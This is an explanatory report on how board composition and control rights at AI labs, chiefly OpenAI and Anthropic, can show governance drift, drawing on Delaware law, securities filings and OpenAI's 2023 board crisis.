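# Board composition and control rights as indicators of governance drift at AI labs

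## What control of an AI lab consists of, and why a change in it might matter

Governance drift at an AI lab is a change over time in who can direct the lab, away from people bound to its stated mission and towards investors, founders or managers. The idea applies to companies that committed to a public purpose when they were founded and then needed a great deal of private money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both examples. In 2026 Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public.

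Outsiders cannot attend an AI lab's board meetings, but they can often obtain the list of directors and the documents that determine who chooses them. This report therefore uses board composition and control rights as its two indicators. Control rights are legal powers to elect or remove directors, veto a decision, or change the rules that grant such powers.

### Stockholders, directors and officers

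A company's board of directors has the authority to manage it, and any oversight by its owners, the stockholders, is indirect, according to a law-school text on Open Casebook. Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Section 142 leaves the choice of officers, including the chief executive, to the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or to the board.

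Stockholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter requires an election of directors every year and gives each share one vote. It awards seats by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes win even if none of them has more than half.

Nearly all of this is a default that the charter (formally the certificate of incorporation, which a company files with the state) can change. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a charter can create classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers, and section 141 lets it reserve board seats for the holders of one class. A share can therefore carry a large financial stake and no votes, or the reverse. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that has run OpenAI's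 business since October 2025. Yet the Foundation held 26% of the company when the new arrangement took effect, while Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Four powers

When OpenAI (2025) announced in May that its nonprofit would keep control of the business, Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* asked what "control" meant. The question matters because the word covers at least four powers, and different people can hold each of them.

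Most people look first at the power to elect directors. This power is better measured by the share of board votes it carries, together with who may change the board's size, than by the usual count of seats. A group that elects three of five directors has a majority, but loses it if somebody else enlarges the board to seven and fills the new seats. Under Section 141, the bylaws set the board's size unless the charter fixes it, and a charter may give some directors more votes than others.

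Directors know that whoever can remove them need not wait for the next election. By default, holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director with or without cause, such as misconduct. But if one class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. And if the board has staggered terms, with only part of it up for election each year, stockholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise.

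The right to remove directors can also be held by more parties than the right to elect them. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's earlier restructuring plans, describes the Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as exclusive and its right to remove them as non-exclusive. Others could therefore remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, but only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

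Neither power gives its holder direct control over the chief executive. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outsiders that elects some of the company's directors. A company spokesperson said in December 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had chosen three of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reaches the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus. The trust would have to replace directors and then rely on the new ones to act, which takes longer and leaves them room to disagree.

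A veto lets its holder block a decision but not initiate one. The OpenAI Foundation has a veto over safety and security decisions, which Not For Private Gain says extends to halting the release of a model. A right to notice is weaker, though it can look much the same on paper. Anthropic's description of its trust lists "protective provisions", but these only require the company to notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation. The trustees can object or start replacing directors, but they cannot block the action.

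The power to amend the rules governs the other three. Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, sets the default procedure:

1. The board adopts a resolution proposing the change.
2. A majority of the outstanding voting stock approves it.
3. If the change would harm the powers or special rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class approves it too.

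A charter may require a larger vote, and then only a vote of that size can lower the requirement. If the charter gives some shares extra votes, section 212 counts the majority in the second step by votes rather than shares, so a single share with 50.1% of the votes is a majority. A body that elects every director today but cannot block an amendment keeps that power only as long as others choose not to amend the charter.

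### What directors owe, and to whom

Fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit, limit what directors can do. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on a state website, names two, loyalty and care, which directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. Roughly, loyalty rules out self-dealing and care requires informed decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who have met both duties. When Anthropic explained its trust, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. It concluded that all the main mechanisms of accountability push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first.

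A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors serve its charitable purpose, which state attorneys general enforce. When a nonprofit controls a business, its directors run the business, or choose the people who do, to serve that purpose. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, describes OpenAI as having in effect made a contract with California and Delaware to stick to its mission. Obsolete noted that either state's attorney general could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring, but Frazier doubts that attorneys general still have the resources and political will to hold companies to account.

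A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose board must consider more than stockholders' financial interests. Section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires the board to balance those interests with the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not rank them. OpenAI describes its PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", which is stronger wording than the statute's "balance".

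On its face, the balancing duty constrains a board very little. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could meet that standard whether it released a risky model for the revenue or shelved it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest in striking the balance, so a director whose wealth depends on the share price can still be "disinterested".

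Enforcement rights are narrower still. Members of the public cannot sue, because section 365 gives directors no duty to them on account of the public benefit. Section 367 reserves such suits for stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, stockholders would need $30 billion worth of shares to sue before a listing, but only $2 million worth after it. A listing may well add pressure towards profit, but it also lets small holders sue, whether they think the board cares too little about the mission or too much. A PBC must also report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

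Delaware made it easier to leave PBC status in 2020. The legislature lowered the required vote, for conversions in either direction, from two-thirds of the outstanding shares to a majority (Micheletti, *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). The governor signed the change on 16 July 2020 (Potter Anderson, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). The same law removed the appraisal rights that had let dissenting stockholders demand a cash valuation of their shares. A company can now leave PBC status through the ordinary amendment procedure of section 242. Probably no class of stock would get a separate vote, since deleting a public benefit clause need not change the rights attached to any share. A company that wants to make leaving harder has to put a stricter requirement in its own charter.

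So the PBC form lets a board favour the mission but does not require it to. Anthropic gave much the same reason for adding a trust, saying that the form gave its directors latitude but left them accountable only to stockholders.

### Where the two labs began

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its leaders came to think that donations could not pay for such expensive work, and in 2019 they created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. The arm capped investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. Under its founding papers, only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the arm at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where the investors' interests and the mission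 might conflict. The operating agreement, which Frazier quotes, gave the duty to the mission precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". In 2025, OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced that the arm had become OpenAI Group, a PBC still controlled by the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a PBC in February 2021 after disagreements over AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Its first investment documents provided for a committee that would elect a director from 2023. That year, Anthropic replaced the planned committee with the LTBT, five trustees with no financial stake who can elect and remove directors through a special class of shares, Class T stock. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed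 or the company hit fundraising milestones, and would have its majority within four years. The same charter change gave newer investors their own seat. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), by the trust's outside lawyers, explains that trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The trust's powers can be changed in three ways: by agreement between the trustees and the stockholders; by agreement between the trustees and the directors, until the trust can elect a majority; or by a large enough supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees. The lawyers describe the supermajority route as a failsafe, and the required vote rises over time.

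The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's LTBT are the two mission holders, the bodies that should hold control for the sake of the mission. OpenAI's nonprofit had full control in 2019, so almost any change was bound to reduce it. Anthropic had no working mission holder for two years and then added one in steps, so its early record looks good on this measure partly because it started from zero. Any comparison between the labs has to consider both how much control the mission holder has and whether that control is growing or shrinking.

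### Why watch control at all

The argument for the indicator starts from the claim that a lab's mission and its commercial interests sometimes conflict. Anthropic holds that the two are compatible in most day-to-day decisions, and that commercial success funds its safety research. It built the trust for rare, large conflicts, such as when a company might have to choose between checking a new model for catastrophic risks and getting to market before a rival.

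A court is unlikely to settle such a conflict, since the balancing duty allows either answer. Employees, customers and governments can push, but the board decides, and the directors answer to whoever can replace them. Because PBC law is weak, it matters much more who chooses the directors than it would if the statute dictated the outcome.

A shift in control should show up before conduct changes. A new share class or an extra board seat is set out in a dated document, while a decision to cut a safety test short may leave no public trace. Investors who win the right to elect a board majority must also elect it before it can vote on anything. The shift will not always show up first, because some agreements are private and managers can change course without any shift in control. Some charter amendments also leave control unchanged. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's charters and found that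 the 2021 version described the public benefit as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions described it as humanity's long-term benefit. This changed the wording of the mission but did not by itself give anyone more power.

This argument assumes that people use the formal power they have and that their interests predict how they will use it. Neither assumption is reliable. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days, so the legal power to dismiss him did not settle who ran the lab. Interests may also be a poor guide to votes, since an investor's director might vote for caution because a disaster would ruin the investment, and a trustee with no financial stake might vote for speed for the sake of safety. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety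 only if it also leads in technology and commerce. If either assumption fails, a shift in control still changes what could happen at a lab, but it is a poor predictor of what will happen.

### Three directions of drift

Investors are the obvious group to watch. Their influence can grow if they gain board seats or vetoes, or if directors whom no investor elected come to own so much stock that they think like investors. The investor seat that Anthropic created in 2023 is the kind of change to record, though one seat in five falls far short of control.

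Control can also pass to founders. In September 2026 The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold a single share, the Class F stock, with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. Buyers of the public shares get the other 49.9% between them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the trust keeps its right to elect most of the board. Anthropic's filing presents the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and the share shields them from market pressure. They have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it. However, Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Moving votes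 from investors to founders is not drift away from the mission holder, because the investors never were the mission holder, but taking the final say over the rules from the trust would be.

Growing influence by managers is the hardest shift to detect, because it doesn't require a new share class. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of the LTBT. Under the design that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing new trustees, and the company may withhold information from them in some circumstances. This gives managers influence but not control, since the trustees still make the appointment and have a broad right to ask for information. When OpenAI's 2025 structure took effect, Altman held one of eight votes on the Foundation's board, which appoints the directors who supervise him. At Anthropic, founders and managers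 are hard to separate for now, since Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president. Influence of this sort may never appear in a charter amendment, and would be visible, if at all, in who gets the seats.

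## Collect the documents and sort the directors

To judge whether control of a lab has shifted, an outsider needs a dated record of every change to the board and control rights, with the document that proves each change. Some documents create a power, while others only describe it. A few of the most important documents are private, so the record also has to show where evidence is missing.

### What each source can prove

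The charter ranks first because it creates the powers that other documents describe. Delaware's Division of Corporations sells copies to anyone, including amendments and old versions, so an outsider can compare them line by line. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counts seven board seats in the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026. Holders of common stock elect two directors, holders of preferred stock (the class that venture investors usually buy) elect one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four. The chief executive breaks ties, which a count of seats would not show. One of the trust's seats was vacant in October 2026, so if the six sitting directors had split evenly, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would normally have had the deciding vote.

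Comparing charters can also raise false alarms. The trust's Class T holding fell from 1,000 shares to one in the September amendment, but the trust lost no power because the company had merged every thousand Class T shares into one.

A charter's main weakness is that it can refer to private contracts. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required either 61% of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director to approve certain decisions. The list of those decisions was in a private agreement, so an outsider could prove that the right existed without knowing what it covered.

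Securities filings come next. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts it online for free. Investors can sue over material misstatements in it, so companies draft it carefully. An S-1 covers much that a charter omits, such as who owns how many shares, what the directors earn and which of them the company considers independent. The attached exhibits are also worth searching. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) searched the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's filing and reported that Amazon caps its stake at 12% and that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

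A document's filing date can differ from the date it becomes public and the date the changes it describes take effect. Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 confidentially on 1 June 2026, but the public version is dated 26 October, so outsiders could not read the fullest account of the company's governance for almost five months. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company would issue the founders' Class F share "immediately prior to the completion of this offering". Until then the filing was evidence of a plan, and the proof of the change is the charter that takes effect when the offering closes.

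OpenAI's listing was still only a reported plan in September 2026, so the nearest equivalent for OpenAI is a pair of published regulators' agreements from its 2025 restructuring: a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general and a statement of no objection from Delaware's. They prove what OpenAI promised and which officials can enforce those promises, but not that it complied. Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 commitments against the public record and rated only five as plainly met. It presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because the public record held no evidence either way. Anthropic never converted from a nonprofit, so it has no agreement of this kind.

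Sworn testimony is the best outside evidence of what happens inside a boardroom, because witnesses face cross-examination and can be prosecuted for lying. In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. However, witnesses only answer the questions that lawyers ask, and the public still doesn't know when or why the committee made those requests. Transcripts of federal trials are available for a fee through PACER, the courts' online docket, often after a wait.

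Company announcements are free and reliable for names and dates, but less reliable on who chose a director. When Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, Anthropic said that the trust had appointed him, but when Chris Liddell joined, it said only that stockholders and the trust elect the board. loops inferred that Liddell holds a trust seat because other people already filled the three seats that stockholders elect. The inference is sound, but the record should label it as an inference.

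Press reports are often the earliest source and the weakest evidence. They can be right. The Straits Times carried a Reuters account of the founders' 50.1% vote, based on a copy of the filing, about a month before the public S-1 confirmed it. Other reports are better treated as leads. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries Wall Street Journal reporting in German, states that the trust can stop company decisions, but in the charter loops found only a right to advance notice of certain actions.

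A second, more important lead comes from Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which reports that the trust will elect three of seven directors outright. The trust also nominates another director, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If this is correct, the trust can be sure of only three votes, which is not a majority. Head Topics is a news aggregator and gives the founders' vote as 51% rather than 50.1%, so its details need checking. But according to the S-1's cover, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and that word often signals an exception. The full text of the new charter would settle the matter.

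### Papers that outsiders have not seen

Several of the documents that define control at the two labs were still private in the autumn of 2026.

| Document | What it would settle | Last reported as unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: trust agreement | How trustees are chosen, and how stockholders could override or dissolve the trust | 7 October 2026, loops |
| Anthropic: voting agreement | Whether the trust has promised to elect directors in a particular way | 7 October 2026, loops |
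| Anthropic: investors' rights agreement | What further powers the preferred stockholders' director has | 7 October 2026, loops |
| OpenAI: support and services agreement | What staff and resources the company must give the Foundation | September 2026, Not For Private Gain |
| OpenAI: the Foundation board's written consent on the SSC | How far the committee's authority extends | September 2026, Not For Private Gain |
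| OpenAI: contract granting the SSC's approval right | Which company actions need the committee's approval | September 2026, Not For Private Gain |

The dates in the last column matter because a listing forces a company to publish documents. loops expected that Anthropic might publish the trust and voting agreements as part of that process. SEC rules require a company to attach its charter, its bylaws and the instruments that define its security holders' rights to its S-1, so an investors' rights agreement normally becomes public at this stage. The trust agreement is less certain to be published, since it mainly governs the trustees. The S-1's exhibit index lists every attached document, so it is the place to check before repeating that one of Anthropic's documents is secret. OpenAI's three documents will probably stay private until it files for its own listing, unless it releases them voluntarily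 or under a court order.

Outsiders who can't read a governance document have little basis for either suspicion or trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the worry that anyone who read the trust agreement would immediately conclude that the trust has no real power. It also warned that the drafters could have weakened the trust unintentionally. There is some evidence against the strong version of this worry, since loops found nothing in the charter that lets stockholders override the trust, and the trust must consent before its Class T share can be converted into ordinary stock. But the supermajority route to overriding the trust that Anthropic's lawyers described must then be in another document, presumably the trust agreement, so the most important limit on the trust is in a document that outsiders had not read.

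The legal form does not require this secrecy. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, publishes the agreement for its own Delaware trust, including the amendments of June and December 2025.

### Choose the starting date

Drift is a change over time, so its size and even its direction can depend on where the record begins. On 16 November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, three of its six directors worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By the end of that month the board consisted of three outsiders. In September 2026 Altman was the only employee on it, according to Not For Private Gain. Someone who starts the record on 16 November finds that employees went from three seats to one, while someone who starts it two weeks later finds that they went from none to one and could report that management was regaining influence.

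Both counts are accurate, but the earlier date is the better baseline. The three-person board was a stopgap to end a crisis, and everyone expected it to grow. In general, the record should start from the last settled arrangement before the event under study.

Proposals are also poor baselines, because drift is a change between arrangements that actually governed the company. OpenAI's 2025 structure looks like an improvement when compared with its abandoned plan to end the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain compares the 2025 structure with OpenAI's original one, which did govern the company, and calls the surviving safeguards "notably weaker". The comparison with the abandoned plan is still useful for judging what the campaigners and the attorneys general achieved.

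A comparison between the labs needs the same rule for when each record starts. A reasonable rule is to start when the lab first had both outside investors and a working mission holder, which was 2019 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic. Starting in 2021 would favor Anthropic, because it had no mission holder then that could be weakened.

Morley and colleagues described a timetable for the trust's seats, which gives a second reference point. The trust could gain seats and still be behind schedule, so it helps to record both the seats it is entitled to fill and the seats it has filled.

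### Ask three questions about every director

Newspapers and companies tend to sort directors into insiders and independents. For the study of drift this loses too much, and it is better to record the answers to three separate questions:

1. Who elected this person, and who can remove them?
2. What do they, or their employer, gain from the lab?
3. Do they work there?

The answers often differ. A venture capitalist may never have worked at the lab but owe her seat to investors. A professor chosen by the mission holder may receive a stock grant that becomes worth far more than his salary.

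Asking who chose each director hardly separates the directors at OpenAI, because the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and the Foundation's board chooses its own members. Sorting them therefore depends mostly on their outside interests. The first question is much more useful at Anthropic, where three different groups elected directors before the listing.

The answer to the second question should include a size and a direction as well as a yes or no. Shares are the simplest case. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists about 245 million Class A shares for Dario Amodei and 241 million for Daniela Amodei, including certain stock options. An investor-aligned director is one whom investors elect, or whose own wealth or employer gains materially from the lab's financial success. By that definition, both Amodeis are investor-aligned as well as managers.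 Even the fifth they have not pledged to charity is a fortune. The label describes their financial interests, and they may well vote against those interests.

Contracts are harder to classify than shares. A supplier gains when the lab spends more. A customer gains from better models but may lose when the lab raises its prices, and a competitor gains when the lab does badly. All three have an outside interest, but only the supplier clearly gains from the lab's growth.

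### Two legal tests of independence

Stock exchanges and courts both have tests for an independent director, and neither was designed to detect drift from a mission.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list, decides whether a director is independent by combining fixed limits with the board's judgement. Its Listing Rule 5605 excludes executives, employees and anyone who was an employee in the past three years. It also excludes anyone who received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, apart from board fees and a few other exceptions. A director who is an executive, partner or controlling stockholder of a firm that trades with the company is excluded if the payments in a year exceed the greater of $200,000 and 5% of the recipient's gross revenue. The board must then decide whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgement.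 Owning shares, even a great many, does not by itself disqualify a director.

Delaware's courts assess a director's independence separately for each decision. They ask whether the director had a personal interest in it, or was so close to someone with an interest that it could sway the vote. Friendships, careers and shared investments can all count, including ties that a fixed limit on payments would miss. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), for example, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director of the games company Zynga who co-owned an aeroplane with its controlling stockholder.

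A 2025 amendment to section 144 of the Delaware Code has since brought the two tests closer together. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's criteria, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in transactions to which he or she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut the presumption. Under the amendment, election by an interested person is also not, by itself, evidence that a director is interested. Anthropic's directors can benefit from the presumption once its shares are listed, but OpenAI's cannot while the company stays private.

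Both tests therefore give little weight to who elected a director, and Nasdaq's also gives little weight to share ownership. They exist mainly to protect stockholders from self-dealing by managers and controllers. An investor with a large stake can be very good at preventing self-dealing and still have the kind of influence that should worry a mission holder.

### Hard cases

David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026. Vélez founded and runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince is chairman and chief executive of the custody bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Neither works at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's website profiles both companies as customers, and that this may create conflicts of interest.

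Nasdaq's independence rule doesn't bind OpenAI, and even if it did, it would allow large payments from a director's company. When a customer pays a lab, the limit is 5% of the lab's revenue, because the lab is the recipient. At a lab with revenue of $20 billion a year, the limit is $1 billion, so Nubank or BNY could be a very large customer and its chief executive would still pass. A Delaware court would instead look at the director's interest in the particular decision. Either man would have an obvious interest in a vote on what banks pay for OpenAI's models, and a much weaker one in most other votes. His interest in a vote to withdraw a model that his bank relied on would depend on how hard the model was to replace.

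The customer tie alone does not make either man investor-aligned, because a bank that buys a service does not profit when the seller does. Evidence that either man or his bank owned OpenAI shares would change this classification.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has a closer tie. He co-founded and runs Sierra, which sells customer-service agents built partly on OpenAI's models. A large bank could probably change suppliers with some trouble, but models are the main component of Sierra's product. Sierra also stands to lose if OpenAI sells similar agents. Taylor's outside interest is therefore stronger than a bank chief's and less predictable, because Sierra benefits from OpenAI's technical progress but not from its expansion into Sierra's market.

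Adam D'Angelo, a director since before the 2023 crisis, runs Quora, which owns Poe. Poe gives its subscribers access to chatbots from OpenAI and several rivals, so it depends on OpenAI as a supplier and competes with ChatGPT for users. In November 2023 OpenAI launched a tool for building custom chatbots that resembled one of Poe's own features. D'Angelo has a clear conflict of interest in decisions like that one, where his commercial interests oppose those of OpenAI's investors. An analyst who used the number of directors with commercial ties to measure investor influence would wrongly count him as aligned with the investors.

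Yasmin Razavi is a simpler case. She is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm that invested in Anthropic. The holders of voting preferred stock elected her, according to loops. She is investor-aligned on both parts of the definition, though she doesn't work at Anthropic and Nasdaq's rule would not exclude her merely because her firm owns shares. Investors don't always get a board seat. Amazon had invested $8 billion by early 2025 and had no seat, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*.

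The answer to the first question can change even if the director stays on the board. Under the structure in Anthropic's S-1, the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote for every director the trust doesn't elect. If Razavi stays on after the listing, she will owe her seat mainly to the founders. Her firm's stake would be the same, so her answer to the second question would not change.

The trust elected Reed Hastings, a billionaire who co-founded Netflix and ran it for 25 years. *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that the trust's chair, Buddy Shah, cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's social challenges. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for an initiative on AI and humanity. He does not work at Anthropic, so on the first and third questions he is about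 as far from investors and managers as a director can be.

The second question is still open for Hastings. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", but that requirement doesn't extend to the directors they elect. A trust-elected director may own Anthropic stock, and the place to check is the S-1's tables of ownership and directors' pay. Hastings is so wealthy that any given grant matters less to him than it would to a professor, but he could still have a stake that is large even by his standards.

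The question about customer ties that critics put to OpenAI's bankers applies equally to Narasimhan, whom the trust also elected. He runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic named healthcare and the life sciences as fields where AI has some of its greatest potential. If Novartis buys Claude, he has the same kind of tie as Vélez and Vince, and the record should note such ties at both labs.

### Whose definition of independence

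OpenAI promised the attorneys general that a majority of OpenAI Group's directors would be independent, but the agreements let the board decide whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. If independence means only not being an employee, every director except Altman qualifies. The company presents its directors' business backgrounds as a strength. Taylor said that the two bankers' experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world", Dina reported.

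Not For Private Gain rates the same commitment as "potentially noncompliant". It argues that most directors on both boards run companies that are significant customers or hold interests in the sector, to a degree that could affect their judgement when the mission and profit diverge. It has asked OpenAI to publish the standard it uses, the names of the directors who meet it and the members of the committees that must be fully independent.

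The loosest reading of OpenAI's promise of an independent majority is too weak to be useful here, because it would count a board of investors as independent. The critics' reading suits the question better but is rather broad. It groups customers, competitors and shareholders together, although their interests differ, and almost any board of experienced executives will include customers of a widely used product. The critics' request for the standard and the names is reasonable, because outsiders can't check the promised majority without them.

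The trust's power over Anthropic's board makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which frees it from some of the usual independence requirements. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that handles nominations, according to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?* So an exemption that Anthropic has because an outside body controls it gives one of its managers a role in choosing directors. But Hastings is lead independent director, and the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Liddell, who both hold trust seats and are not employees.

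Anthropic's critics object more to its directors' priorities than to their business ties. According to a summary, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the company's governance is weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and that at least one director appointed by the trust has no visible focus on existential risk. The three questions would not detect this lack of focus because they measure whom a director depends on, and a director with no ties to investors or managers can still care little about the mission.

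## Track a board's membership over time: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's board shrank from nine directors to six during 2023 and to three after the crisis that November, then grew to eleven by September 2026. Of the six directors just before the crisis, only Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo were on the board in December 2026. The nonprofit kept full legal control of the business until October 2025, so the changes before then were almost entirely in who held the seats.

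### From nine directors to six

At the start of 2023 three of the nine directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, who was both president and chair of the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The six outsiders were:

- D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora
- Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn
- Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink
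- Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Hoffman left in March, citing potential conflicts of interest from his investments in other AI companies. Zilis left the same month, while Musk was setting up a rival lab. Hurd left in the summer to run for president. The New York Times later reported that the remaining directors could not agree on replacements, so the three seats stayed empty.

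These departures made Altman easier to dismiss, even though they raised the employees' share of the board from a third to a half. As the board shrank from nine members to six, a majority fell from five votes to four, and some of the departed outsiders had been on good terms with him. The employees' share alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of management's control. Sutskever testified under oath in 2025 in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

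### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, at noon in San Francisco, Altman joined a video call that Sutskever had arranged and learned that the board had dismissed him. Four of the six directors had voted for it: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. The three outside directors could not have done it without Sutskever. The four also removed Brockman from the board, though they wanted him to stay on as president. In their public statement they gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

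On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. He told staff that the board had not acted over malfeasance or over the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

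Altman came back to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

The employees' letter, which appeared on Monday, called on every director to resign and demanded that Altman and Brockman return. It named Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as suitable new directors. The signatories warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 500 people signed at first, and within about a day the number reached 738 of roughly 770, or 96%. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's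 actions.

Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced a settlement. Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither would regain his board seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, also joined. The new board formally took over on 29 November.

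No control rights changed hands during those five days. Even on Monday, three of the four remaining directors stood by the dismissal, and nobody outside the board had the power to remove them. They gave way because almost all the staff were threatening to leave. Microsoft, which had no board seat, vote or veto, made that threat credible by offering to hire them.

The letter is weaker evidence about whether the board was right. The signatories knew little about the directors' reasons, the share sale was at risk, and it must have been awkward to refuse once most colleagues had signed. Still, 96% is so high that it is hard to believe money and social pressure explain all of it.

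### What the directors objected to

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and Taylor and Summers supervised. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024 but not the full findings. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, they found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. They concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had moved quickly, had not warned the main stakeholders, completed an inquiry or let Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company.

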